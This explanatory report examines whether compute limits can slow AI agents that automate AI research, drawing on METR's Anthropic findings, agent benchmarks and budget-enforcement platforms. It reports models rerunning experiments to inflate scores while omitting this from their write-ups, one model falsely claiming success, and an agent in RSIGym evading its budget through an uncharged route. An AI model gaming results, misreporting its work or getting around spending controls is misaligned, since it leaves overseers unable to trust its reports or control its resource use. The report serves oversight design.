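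Davidson estimates that ρ is between −0.2 and 0. Within that range, the formula gives similar results until labour has grown by about five orders of magnitude, so compute would become a hard limit only late in an explosion. He gives a tentative 10 to 40 percent chance that software alone could produce the equivalent of a 100,000-fold increase in training compute in under a year. He also accepts that a sceptic could believe in a low ceiling without contradiction.

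Even at Davidson's parameter values, halving experiment compute today would slow research by about 30 percent. Davidson doubts a separate claim, that a fixed supply of compute would keep progress from accelerating as labour grew. Someone who wants more time could accept his whole argument and still favour a cut, though the benefit might not last, because improving agents could make up for the slowdown. The formulas also treat every experiment as the same kind of input, although some important discoveries may need very little compute.

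### METR's measurements at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best public evidence on what happens when AI adds a lot of research labour. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the project and held about 15 interviews. It also examined data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models for the work but no other payment.

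The main published measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines results on many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the best scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had from March 2024 until then, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. The difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

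Some acceleration seems likely, but benchmarks are a limited way to measure it. They mostly test tasks with clear answers, and Anthropic's models are close to the maximum score on more and more of them.

METR attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, but this is a judgement that it calls substantially uncertain. It thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the speedup in late 2025. Ajeya Cotra writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic redacted the reasons for believing that AI is now the main cause. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the full version.

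Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's finding of no obvious bottleneck applies to the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, estimates of algorithmic progress, and key intermediate measurements. It could remove any non-public information, and it told METR that it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on the redacted material. METR also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing everything might not have settled the question.

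As part of the project, METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between safety and capabilities. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR reached a conclusion.

Cotra works backwards from the doubling to estimate how much AI must be helping researchers. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so they would have to improve 2 to 3 times as fast to double the overall rate. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, and only labour has sped up, labour must speed up by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the present requirement to perhaps 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times, though people are often poor judges of their own productivity.

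If the true figure is 10, the agents' inference may be a better target for rationing than their experiments. If a company switched off its agents but kept the same experiment compute, research on algorithms would slow to 0.1^0.55, or 28 percent, of its current pace by Greenblatt's formula. Halving experiment compute instead would slow it to 73 percent. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how many GPU-hours each cut would free up, so the two can't be directly compared as uses of a limited budget. But a limit that excluded inference would miss a large part of what compute now does for research.

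### Did AI or compute produce the speedup?

Cotra's calculation assumes that growth in experiment compute did not speed up along with growth in labour. Tadepalli thinks it probably did. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in experiment compute.

Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a short AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, goes through the assumptions, though its details deserve some caution. According to Barlark, METR's only other comment on research compute was that it saw no significant bottleneck in experiment compute over the next twelve months. Tadepalli thinks this is true because Anthropic can give its researchers more compute.

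The argument uses Greenblatt's formula. Suppose AI makes researchers *K* times as productive. They now have more ideas worth testing, so each GPU-hour is worth more to the company. If extra compute costs the same per unit, the company does best when it also multiplies research compute by *K*. The pace of research then rises by a factor of *K*^0.55 × *K*^0.45 = *K*. On a logarithmic scale, labour contributes 55 percent of that gain and compute 45 percent. Tadepalli splits METR's 80 percent in the same proportions, attributing 44 percent to AI and 36 percent to compute. The other 20 percent remains unexplained.

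The two accounts imply very different estimates of how useful Claude is. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling overall progress requires algorithms to improve 2.5 times as fast. To achieve this, AI must have sped up labour 5.3 times if only labour changed, but 2.5 times is enough if compute kept up with labour.

The two accounts also differ on what a compute limit would have done. If Tadepalli is right, and leaving aside the unexplained 20 percent, keeping Anthropic's research compute on its earlier trend would have prevented more than half of the acceleration. With a 2.5-fold gain in labour, algorithms would have improved about 1.7 times as fast as before, and overall progress would have been about 1.4 times as fast instead of twice as fast. If experiment compute never rose above trend, the same limit would have changed nothing, although a cut below the trend would still have slowed research.

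Tadepalli recognises that the assumption that extra compute always costs the same is probably false. To get more compute, a company has to buy chips in a tight market or take them from training and paying customers. If each additional chip costs more, the company adds fewer, and AI's share of the credit is larger. But by Tadepalli's calculation, that share reaches 80 percent only if the cost of additional compute rises very steeply, by a factor of about 2.5 with every doubling of compute. If labour and compute are complements, AI's share stays below 75 percent even when the cost rises fourfold with every doubling.

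Anthropic might also have been slow to move compute. If AI accounted for 80 percent of the combined gain from labour and compute, research compute must have grown less than a third as much, on a logarithmic scale, as Tadepalli's model recommends. Tadepalli finds this hard to believe because Anthropic had a year to adjust and presumably reviews its allocation every month. But OpenAI had to take chips from research to keep an image generator running, which makes such a shortfall more plausible.

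METR's figure would also hold if labour's exponent were much larger, and Tadepalli considers an exponent of 0.9. But Epoch AI's estimates indicate that AI companies spend less on staff than on research compute. If they spend on each input in proportion to its contribution, labour's exponent should be below 0.55, which would imply an even larger contribution from compute.

The interviews with Anthropic's staff fit Tadepalli's account fairly well. One researcher told METR that people could now try ten ideas at once and see which worked. Another said they were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute". Trying ten ideas takes more compute than trying one, unless the experiments are smaller.

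METR and Tadepalli may partly be dividing the same gain in different ways. METR may have credited AI with the effect of the extra compute, reasoning that Anthropic had little reason to buy it until AI gave researchers more to test. That is a fair account of what started the acceleration. But someone deciding whether to restrict compute needs to know what would have happened without the extra chips, and Tadepalli's calculation comes closer to estimating that.

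Still, Tadepalli infers from Anthropic's incentives that its experiment compute grew. A monthly record of the company's research GPU-hours since 2024, with training runs and the agents' inference listed separately, would show whether it did.

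## Can AI agents make important discoveries on a small budget?

Some experiments are much more informative than others, so an agent that chooses them well could make progress with a smaller compute quota. How much that would weaken a compute limit depends on how much compute important discoveries take and how good agents are at finding the ones that need little.

### What past innovations cost

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations that Meta and DeepSeek used in the openly released language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 or in their predecessors. All 36 concern pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. For each innovation, Barnett estimated the total number of arithmetic operations used to train all the models in the paper that introduced it, and recorded how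 fast the researchers' hardware was.

The transformer is the design behind almost all of today's language models, and training the original took 4 × 10^19 operations on one machine with eight GPUs. A single H100 GPU can do about 10^15 operations a second, so at full speed it would need about 11 hours. Training runs don't reach full speed, but even at 40 percent the work would take only 28 GPU-hours. The modest experiment in the earlier invented example uses 64 GPU-hours, more than twice as much.

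Newer innovations took more computing. Among those that needed more than a trivial amount of training, the number of operations per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year (95 percent confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), and the speed of the hardware used grew 2.1-fold a year. The amount of computing a dollar bought grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so cheaper chips can't explain the growth. If both trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will take about 10^24 operations and hardware equal to 1,000 H100s. At 40 percent of full speed, those operations would take roughly 690,000 GPU-hours, or nearly six weeks of the agents' whole quota in the invented example.

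Barnett then found that a strict cap, set at either the compute that trained GPT-2 or eight H100s, would have ruled out about half of the innovations. The agents in the invented example had 90 times as many chips as the eight-H100 cap allows. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and thinks the count overstates their effect, because researchers under a cap would have run smaller experiments or run their hardware for longer.

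The main weakness of Barnett's count, which Barnett acknowledges, is that papers report the experiments that worked. Suppose a team has 50 ideas, each takes 64 GPU-hours to test, and one of them works. The paper will show 64 GPU-hours, but the search could have taken up to 3,200. A cap of 640 GPU-hours would leave plenty of room for the successful experiment, but the team could test only ten ideas and would have a one-in-five chance of finding the right one. The count is therefore good evidence about whether a successful experiment would fit under a cap, but much weaker evidence about how many successes researchers would have found.

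The count also weights every innovation equally, though some matter far more than others. If the half that could still have been made under a compute cap were mostly minor, the cap would have slowed progress by much more than half.

### Innovations that pay off only at scale

The biggest innovations may be the ones that need large models. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes work by a University of Chicago team that sorted innovations by whether their benefits appear in small models or only in large ones.

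Multi-query attention is the team's clearest example. A language model uses attention to look back at earlier words. An ordinary model has many attention "heads" working in parallel, and each stores its own data about every earlier word. With multi-query attention, all the heads share one set of data, so a model with 64 heads stores a sixty-fourth as much. This saving matters little in a small model, which has enough memory without it, but in a large model memory can limit how many users a chip serves at once. Researchers introduced the method in 2019 and tested it mostly on small models, where it didn't look very important. Developers of much larger models, including Google's PaLM, later adopted it.

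The team also ran tests on a small version of GPT-2, with about 165 million parameters instead of 1.5 billion. Three innovations that help at any size together improved the model as much as 3.5 times more compute would have. Josephson cites gains of 10 to 50 times or more in large models from innovations that depend on scale, and guesses that these innovations account for about 99 percent of the total gain from better algorithms.

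That 99 percent comes almost entirely from the transformer and its derivatives. The team also classified innovations partly by reading the literature, since it had only enough compute to test small models. And the transformer is an awkward example for the view that such advances take a lot of compute to develop, because by Barnett's count its inventors used the equivalent of about a day on one modern chip. (Eight GPUs were a bigger commitment in 2017 than they are now.)

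The two findings are compatible if researchers can often come up with an idea on small models but need large ones to learn how much it helps. This happened with multi-query attention. Its inventors could even have calculated the memory saving by hand, and needed experiments mainly to check that the model's answers didn't get worse.

DeepSeek is Josephson's example of a company that did well with fewer chips. The final training run for DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million GPU-hours, compared with 30.8 million, on more powerful chips, for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. But Josephson points out that DeepSeek's most valuable innovations work best at scale. And 2.8 million GPU-hours is small only compared with Meta's figure. The agents in the invented example would need 23 weeks to accumulate that much.

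### Limiting small experiments or large ones

It matters which experiments a company limits. If it cuts the total GPU-hours that agents may spend on small tests, the agents can try fewer ideas, though they can partly make up for this by choosing better ones.

A limit on the size of each experiment is harder for agents to get around with clever ideas. They could still produce any number of promising ideas, but they couldn't find out which ones hold up in a large model until someone approved a large run. People would then have a short list of proposed large runs to review, which is easier than reviewing thousands of small jobs. The limit would have to be fairly low, though. Josephson argues that leading companies can identify many scale-dependent innovations with experiments on dozens or hundreds of H100s, well short of a full training run.

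Some innovations need many chips but very few GPU-hours. Nine of Barnett's 36 innovations used almost no training compute, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and researchers only had to check that they ran properly. One of them, ZeRO, splits the memory needed for training across many chips. Testing it took hardware equal to about 50 H100s. An hour of testing on that hardware would use about 50 GPU-hours, a tiny part of a weekly quota, but a limit of eight chips per job would have blocked the test. A company that wants to slow this kind of work has to limit the number of chips as well as the hours.

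### How efficiently agents choose experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments when compute is scarce. It used eight research tasks, kept secret so that no model could have trained on the answers. In an illustrative task that was published but not used, the researcher has to pick 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words) from a pool of about 5 billion, in nine languages, so that a tiny model trained on them predicts good text as well as possible.

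The model under test describes each experiment to a separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, which writes the code, runs it on a single H100 and reports the results. This way a model can't do well just because it is a better programmer. The budget is 40 hours of computing on that chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, who worked with the same coding agent and budget. The baseline for each task is the best human attempt.

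A model's score is the compute the expert needed to reach a result divided by the compute the model needed to reach the same result. If the expert's final result took 40 hours and the model matched it in 20, the model scores 2. If the model never catches up, the score instead compares the compute each needed to reach the model's final result.

Claude Opus 5.5 did best, at 2.3 times the experts' efficiency (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). GPT-4, from 2023, scored 0.03. Efficiency doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every 3 months since then (interval 1.7 to 5 months). The scores of individual models are uncertain because results vary widely between tasks, but Jaffe and Sherburn still found the recent acceleration after nearly every change they made to the analysis.

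### How quickly could efficiency offset a cut?

If the trend continued and applied to a company's real research, with efficiency doubling every *d* months, agents would make up for an *n*-fold cut in their experiment compute after *d* × log₂(*n*) months. The table shows this time for the central estimate, both ends of its range and the older, slower trend.

| Experiment compute left | Doubling every 1.7 months | Every 3 months | Every 5 months | Every 14 months |
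|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 2 months | 3 months | 5 months | 14 months |
| A fifth | 4 months | 7 months | 12 months | 33 months |
| A tenth | 6 months | 10 months | 17 months | 47 months |
| A hundredth | 11 months | 20 months | 33 months | 93 months |

At the central estimate, even if the company cut the agents' compute quota by 90 percent, their experiments would be as productive as before in less than a year. To hold productivity constant, the company would have to halve the quota every three months, leaving a sixteenth of the original after a year.

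A one-time cut delays progress, and the delay remains after the agents regain their old pace. Agents that make up for a fivefold cut in seven months are back where they started, but without the cut they would by then have had five times as much useful experiment compute.

There are several reasons to doubt that the trend would carry over, and the most important may be in TasteVal itself. TasteVal also compares the models' final results, regardless of how quickly they got there. On that measure, Opus 5.5 was only 14 percent ahead of the best experts, and the models' results have doubled every 14.6 months with no sign of speeding up. A company at the frontier mostly needs results that nobody has reached yet, and while agents are getting much faster at reaching a good expert's result, they are only slowly getting better at going beyond it.

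The chip-hours in TasteVal also leave out the agents' own reasoning. An average Opus 5.5 run cost $282. At Jaffe and Sherburn's price of $2.50 an hour, 40 hours on the H100 cost $100, so nearly two-thirds of the total was for running models. These are retail prices, which may not reflect how much compute the models used. In another test, Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran. It became about 1.4 times as efficient, though the uncertainty interval includes no improvement, and its total cost rose by 53 percent. If a company counts reasoning against the agents' quota, extra reasoning will use up some of the compute they save on experiments.

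TasteVal's tasks are also tidier than most research because each comes with a quick, reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested, one older and one newer, fell by roughly half, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. Both models lost about the same proportion, so the test is no evidence that the trend is slower on messy problems.

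Running one experiment at a time on a single chip is also unlike using a company's cluster. A score of 2 means getting the same result in half the time on the same hardware, but that doesn't mean an agent could do the work in the same time with half the chips. A budget of 40 GPU-hours is too small to reveal anything that depends on scale.

The real trend could be faster, too. Each Opus 5.5 run cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's run, including the expert's pay, so a company could afford many more of them. Jaffe and Sherburn also suspect that AI companies have not yet trained models specifically to choose good experiments.

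### Coming up with something new

Jaffe and Sherburn used an AI model to sort 540 of the submissions by originality. It found no component that wasn't already in the literature, either in those submissions or in about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs. The experts' submissions had no new components either, so the result may reflect the short length of the tasks as much as the limits of AI.

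Epoch AI tested invention more directly with InnovationEval, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). Researchers asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to develop a new technique for post-training, the stage that follows pretraining, and gave each model 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. The target was a recent human invention that neither model had seen, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

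Sol and Fable 5 each had 75 times the compute of a TasteVal run. Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain, but it slowed training, and with equal training time it achieved 15 percent. The method also seems to have come from older methods that Sol knew about. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance, although the model claimed it had.

Both models used some of that compute badly. When they got stuck, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the luckiest results, and their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 wrote that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. In TasteVal, Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was real, while the strongest experts first measured the random variation and ignored any improvement smaller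 than that. An agent that skips these checks can appear to use little compute, but someone else then has to spend time and compute to do the checks.

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training but still didn't match its result. Fable 5 fell short even when Epoch AI gave it the paper's text. So the agents had trouble carrying out the paper's idea as well as thinking of it.

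One target supports only limited conclusions. Epoch AI chose SDPO because it had already worked, and most human teams that started from the same place with 3,000 GPU-hours would probably not have found anything as good. The amount of compute in the final paper also doesn't show how much SDPO's inventors spent on ideas they dropped. InnovationEval is good evidence that these models couldn't reliably produce a strong new method in one attempt, but it can't show how often thousands of attempts would succeed.

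METR's expenditure horizon is the budget at which people start to achieve more than an agent for the same money. Agents tend to find the easy improvements quickly and then stall, while people continue to make progress. METR applied this measure to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight H100s. METR estimated that each 1 percent improvement cost about $2,500 in human labor, based on interviews with two contestants and an AI judge's estimates.

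Agents then got up to $10,000 each, including the cost of chips. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5 percent faster and GPT-5.5 about 1 percent, which gave them expenditure horizons of $3,300 and $2,300. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 found no improvements that held up. The exact horizons are unreliable because they depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work. Opus 4.8's would be $120 if a 1 percent improvement took $1,000 of human work and $14,400 if it took $10,000. The more useful finding for a compute limit is that experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks the agents could have managed with far fewer. But it doubts that cheaper experiments would have let them go much further, since they ran out of good ideas before they ran out of money.

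People have made important discoveries in the same contest with very little compute. Two contestants who set 25 records between them each spent about $3,000 to $4,000 on GPUs in total, and one told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute". The contest produced Muon, an optimiser that developers have since adopted widely. If agents become as inventive as the best contestants, a quota of a few thousand GPU-hours won't stop them from finding things like Muon.

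Newer models show early signs of this. The contest's maintainer described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". The LessWrong post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* covers a similar contest, to train a small image classifier quickly. It also attributes most of the gains by Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 to small adjustments to the length of training, whereas Fable introduced changes of its own.

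### Who chooses the question?

In all these tests, people had already chosen the problem, which agents seem to be worse at doing. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals based on the literature up to 2025, then compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The models picked broad directions similar to the researchers' but were much worse at matching their specific approaches. This test is imperfect because a proposal can be good even if nobody published it.

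Other tests rely on expert opinion. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two safety research proposals was better. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for other researchers and 50 percent for guessing. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

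An agent working alone could waste most of a small budget on a poor question, even if it investigates the question efficiently. A company could instead have a researcher pick the question and let the agent choose the experiments, which would combine the researcher's judgement with most of the agent's efficiency. Tests of agents working alone probably understate how well such a team could cope with less compute.

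### Would more compute have helped?

If agents can't make good use of extra compute, taking some away shouldn't hurt them much. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a result consistent with this. In its ResearchArena setup, three agents wrote 117 computer science papers from start to finish, none good enough for a leading conference. Zhang and colleagues then had OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5.4, repeat the eight topics that needed GPUs, using H100s instead of a slower chip. AI reviewers that could inspect the code and logs scored the new papers 4.26 out of 10 on average, compared with 4.51 before.

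Zhang and colleagues conclude that Codex's limiting factor was its ability to design experiments, and their other results support this. Codex planned only about six experiments per paper, and 41 percent of its papers had too little evidence, such as a single small dataset where several were needed. The hardware comparison is weaker evidence. It involved one agent and 24 new papers, so the small drop could easily be chance, and their paper describes the new hardware inconsistently, as one H100 in one place and eight in another.

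GPT-5.4 is also an old model, and newer ones appear to benefit more from a larger budget. EconoTimes' *Larger Budgets Lift Scores for Some AI Models* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher on the FrontierML benchmark with more compute and data. In TasteVal, only 21 percent of GPT-5's runs were still improving after 30 of the 40 GPU-hours, compared with 43 percent of Fable 5.1's. Older models often just adjusted the settings of their first workable solution until the budget ran out.

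Better agents therefore need less compute to reach a given result, but they also lose more when a company withholds compute, because they would have made good use of the extra. A limit that barely affected Codex in early 2026 could considerably hold back a much stronger agent, even if that agent achieved more within the limit than Codex could have with ten times the compute.

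## How do research agents request and spend compute under a budget?

A compute limit constrains an agent only if the agent stays within it. A company can state the limit in the agent's instructions or have separate software refuse any job that would exceed it.

### Stating a budget and enforcing it

Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, tested the two separately. They gave 136 faulty programs to an open model small enough to run without GPUs, and ran each repair task four times under every condition. The cap was 1,532 tokens, enough for about two attempts.

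| Message to the agent | Enforcement | Tokens per run | Runs that fixed the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 10,088 | 73.5% |
| The cap | No | 9,281 | 76.5% |
| None | Yes | 630 | 53.5% |
| An irrelevant sentence | Yes | 602 | 60.7% |
| The cap | Yes | 609 | 57.9% |

When the researchers stated the cap without enforcing it, the agent used six times as many tokens as the cap allowed. Enforcing the cap cut the agent's token use by 94 percent and its success rate by 20 percentage points. Telling the agent about an enforced cap seemed to help a little, but telling it an irrelevant fact about the batch of tests helped at least as much.

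These were short repair jobs, and larger models may follow a stated budget better. Developers can also train agents to stay within a budget. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) reports that agents kept to their budgets more often after training that showed them how much remained. A company that wants a firm limit still needs something outside the agent to enforce it.

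### Checking and charging in RSIGym

*RSIGym* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a research platform with this kind of enforcement. The agent works in a container that has no GPU and holds only its code, data and notes. For anything heavier, it has to call one of five services. These train models, run them, provide answers from stronger models, test candidates on benchmarks, and supply temporary computers for other work. Each run gets a single key that gives access to these services.

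When the agent requests a training run, the training service checks with a central authorization service that the key permits the job and that some budget remains. If so, the job starts. When it ends, the training service reports how much of the budget the job used, and the authorization service deducts that amount and records it in an itemised ledger. The agent can look up its balance at any time, monitor a run's budget use as it proceeds, and cancel the run if the results look poor. Once the balance reaches zero, the services reject every request that would draw on the budget and stop any training run in progress.

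The platform charges for compute after the agent uses it, so an agent with $10 left might start three $8 jobs at once, and each could pass a check of the balance alone. Stopping runs midway limits the overspending. A stricter platform would reserve each job's maximum cost when the agent submits it.

The key also carries permissions, so the check that enforces the budget can also restrict the kind of research the agent does. If the researchers withdraw access to the training service, the agent can change only the harness, the code that surrounds the model and lets it use tools. The researchers can also hold individual training settings fixed or cut off internet access.

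Charging for each job may also discourage waste. In the NanoGPT tests, METR gave its agents continuous access to four H100 nodes, and it thinks this is why they ran so many experiments. In RSIGym, by contrast, an agent uses chips for experiments only while a service is doing work the agent requested.

### What happened when the budget changed

Meng and colleagues had six agents improve the same model on five benchmarks. Each agent could spend $500 per benchmark, or $2,500 in total. Spending ranged from $162 for GPT-6 Sol to $2,084 for Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-6 Sol came last, but otherwise spending did not predict results well. Claude Opus 5 spent $1,910 and did best, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash spent $1,096 and came third.

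They then doubled the budget to $1,000 for Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra on two of the benchmarks. Three of the four scores rose, two of them by less than 3 percentage points, and Opus 5's score on Terminal-Bench fell by 6 points. Each score came from a single run, so these differences could easily be due to chance. None of the four runs used its whole budget, so the experiment shows little about the effect of a tight limit.

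On Terminal-Bench, Opus 5 spent $440 of the $500 budget and then $869 of the $1,000 budget, or 88 and 87 percent. With only two runs, the match could be a coincidence, but the agent may have been pacing itself by the balance it could see. If so, a visible budget affects strong agents even when they never reach the limit.

### Requests and limits in Nexus

*Grow a Research World for AI-Scientists* (Lu, Konan and Liu, 2026) introduces Scientist World, in which AI agents turned 1,000 published AI papers into research tasks for other agents. Every job on the cluster goes through Nexus, a program that sits between the agents and the chips.

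An agent can't start a job itself. It ends its turn by writing a short file with its request, such as one GPU for a larger version of an experiment. Nexus checks the request against four limits:

- the GPU-hours left in the project's budget;
- the number of chips the project may hold at once;
- the groups of machines it may use;
- the longest time a single job may run.

If the request breaks any of the rules, Nexus rejects it. Otherwise, Nexus passes the job to the cluster, which finds a free machine. When the job ends, Nexus saves the logs where the agent can read them, releases the chips and charges the hours to the project. The agent then resumes and decides what to do next.

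Limiting how many GPUs an agent can use at once controls how fast it can spend its budget. Each agent attempting a task got 30 GPU-hours and could hold two GPUs at once, so its budget would last at least 15 hours. With 30 GPUs, it could have spent the whole budget in one hour, before a person had much chance to notice a problem.

Nexus counts every GPU-hour equally, although the cluster contains A100s, H100s and H200s, so an agent that happens to get faster chips can fit more research into its budget. Lu and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. A company could avoid it by measuring budgets in H100-equivalent hours.

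Most agents used far less compute than their limits allowed. The agents that built the tasks could use up to 70 GPU-hours per paper, but the median paper took 0.4. Among the agents that attempted the tasks, GPU-hours explained almost none of the variation in scores. A cut could still have lowered scores, since Lu and colleagues deliberately chose papers that needed little compute, and the agents may have used the most on the problems they found hardest.

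### If nobody answers a review

While a long job runs, Nexus also saves the latest logs at set intervals and wakes the agent to review them. The agent can let the job continue, cancel it or change its plan. This catches many broken runs early, for example when a data file is missing or the model's error keeps rising. If the agent doesn't answer in time, the job continues, because Lu and colleagues didn't want a missing reply to delay work on the chips.

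The opposite default would stop the job. Which default wastes less compute depends on how many runs are broken and how much work a stop destroys. Suppose a run needs 25 GPUs for ten hours and is reviewed every two hours. If the run is broken, letting it continue after a missed review wastes 50 GPU-hours before the next one. If it's healthy and saves checkpoints often, stopping and restarting it might waste 10 GPU-hours. Stopping then wastes less on average when more than a sixth of such runs are broken (10 ÷ 60). Without checkpoints, stopping a healthy run after four hours would waste 100 GPU-hours, so stopping would waste less only if more than two-thirds were broken (100 ÷ 150). Scientist World restarts interrupted jobs from the beginning, so its default of letting them continue probably does save compute.

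In Nexus, the agent that requests a job also reviews it, and agents are often slow to give up. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replayed attempts at puzzles, searches, software repairs and warehouse management, and asked five leading models at each step whether they could still finish. In attempts that eventually failed, the models still predicted success after using 60 percent of the budget, and mostly recognised the failure only in the last fifth. Stopping as soon as a model judged its task impossible would have saved 28 to 64 percent of the tokens in failed attempts and lowered the success rate by only 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

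If people did the reviewing, every message they missed would count as an approval under Nexus's default. The opposite default would prevent agents from continuing without human attention, but it would also stop healthy jobs overnight, and each one would have to wait again for free chips. Reviewing would also take staff time. In the earlier invented example, agents ran 1,890 small experiments a week. Reviewing each for five minutes would take about 158 hours, the work of about four full-time employees. A company could instead let small jobs continue by default and stop large ones unless someone has approved them.

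### A ledger of 1,000 GPU-hours

Suppose an agent has 1,000 GPU-hours to find a better optimiser, and a human reviewer later looks at this invented ledger:

| Jobs | GPU-hours each | Total GPU-hours | Balance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 screening runs | 20 | 200 | 800 |
| 2 larger runs | 250 | 500 | 300 |
| 1 confirmation run | 300 | 300 | 0 |

The reviewer can see that the agent started small, then spent 80 percent of its budget on three jobs. If the company had required human approval for any job above 100 GPU-hours, someone would have answered three requests instead of 13 and still controlled 800 of the 1,000 GPU-hours. The reviewer can also see that the agent has no compute left to repeat the confirmation. If the result is surprising, the agent has to ask for more, which gives people a natural point to step in.

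Real projects can look similar. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that used about 2,400 GPU-hours over ten weeks. Excluding trivial runs, its median run took about two and a half hours, but large validation runs used most of the compute.

The reviewer can't learn from the ledger what the agent tested. The ten screening runs might have compared ten ideas, or tried one idea ten times with different random starting points. In the second case, the best of the ten would score about 1.5 standard deviations above the method's true average through luck alone. An agent that reported only that run could make a useless method look promising, much as GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 did in Epoch AI's test. The second large run might have tested a different method or repeated the first run after a crash, and "confirmation" may be only the agent's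 own label.

Strict rules for confirming results would help with some of this. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* covers 153 attempts by agents at a version of the NanoGPT contest. An agent could use single runs to screen ideas with little compute. To claim a record, it had to train its model eight times from random starting points that it couldn't change, and a locked program then checked the average. If the 300 GPU-hours in the ledger had been spent on a test like that, the reviewer would know much better what the compute had achieved.

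Detailed records would help too. RSIGym keeps the data and objective for every training run, and Scientist World saves the exact code behind each job. A reviewer could use these records to tell whether the ten screening runs were really copies of the same run, but someone would have to read them or write a program to do it.

### Agents use compute twice

The ledger also omits the compute used to run the agent itself. An agent uses compute both to reason and to run experiments, but many projects carefully track only the compute used for experiments. In the ten-week project, the researchers didn't log tokens systematically and could only estimate that the agent had used tens of millions.

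The split between spending on reasoning and spending on experiments varies widely. Experiments made up most of the cost in METR's NanoGPT runs. *AlphaLab* (2026) tested a system of several agents, which used about $120 to $200 of tokens in a campaign of research on language-model training. GPU time for a campaign would have cost roughly $100 to $600. *InferenceBench* (2026) asked agents to make a language model run faster. Twelve two-hour runs needed $48 of GPU time, but the total cost ranged from about $70 to $1,650 depending on the agent's model, so reasoning accounted for about a third to 97 percent of the cost.

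Nexus limited GPU-hours but not token use, and Scientist World's totals show how much such a limit can miss. Building the 1,000 tasks took 2,286 GPU-hours, worth about $5,700 at $2.50 an hour. The agents also read 51 billion tokens, which would add $5,100 even at ten cents per million, a low price for a strong model. The tokens they wrote would add more.

If a company limits only experiments, an agent can still go back over old results, or write a small simulation to use in place of a GPU run, as several of Prime Intellect's agents did. If the company limits only reasoning, an agent can use a few hundred tokens to request thousands of experiments. RSIGym's $500 budget covered experiments but not the agent's own inference. In one run, the agent found it could send other requests through the uncharged route used for its inference, and the researchers stopped the run.

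*Agent in a Bottle* (Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent separate limits of ten hours on one A100 and 5 million tokens. Any calls the agent made to its own model counted toward the token limit, and the run ended when it reached either limit. Under this setup, an agent can't use leftover GPU time for extra reasoning. A single budget, like the dollar totals METR used, would let it choose the most productive mix of GPU time and reasoning. But to set a single budget in GPU-hours, a company would have to work out how much chip time each token takes, which differs from model to model.

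### How performance changes with the token budget

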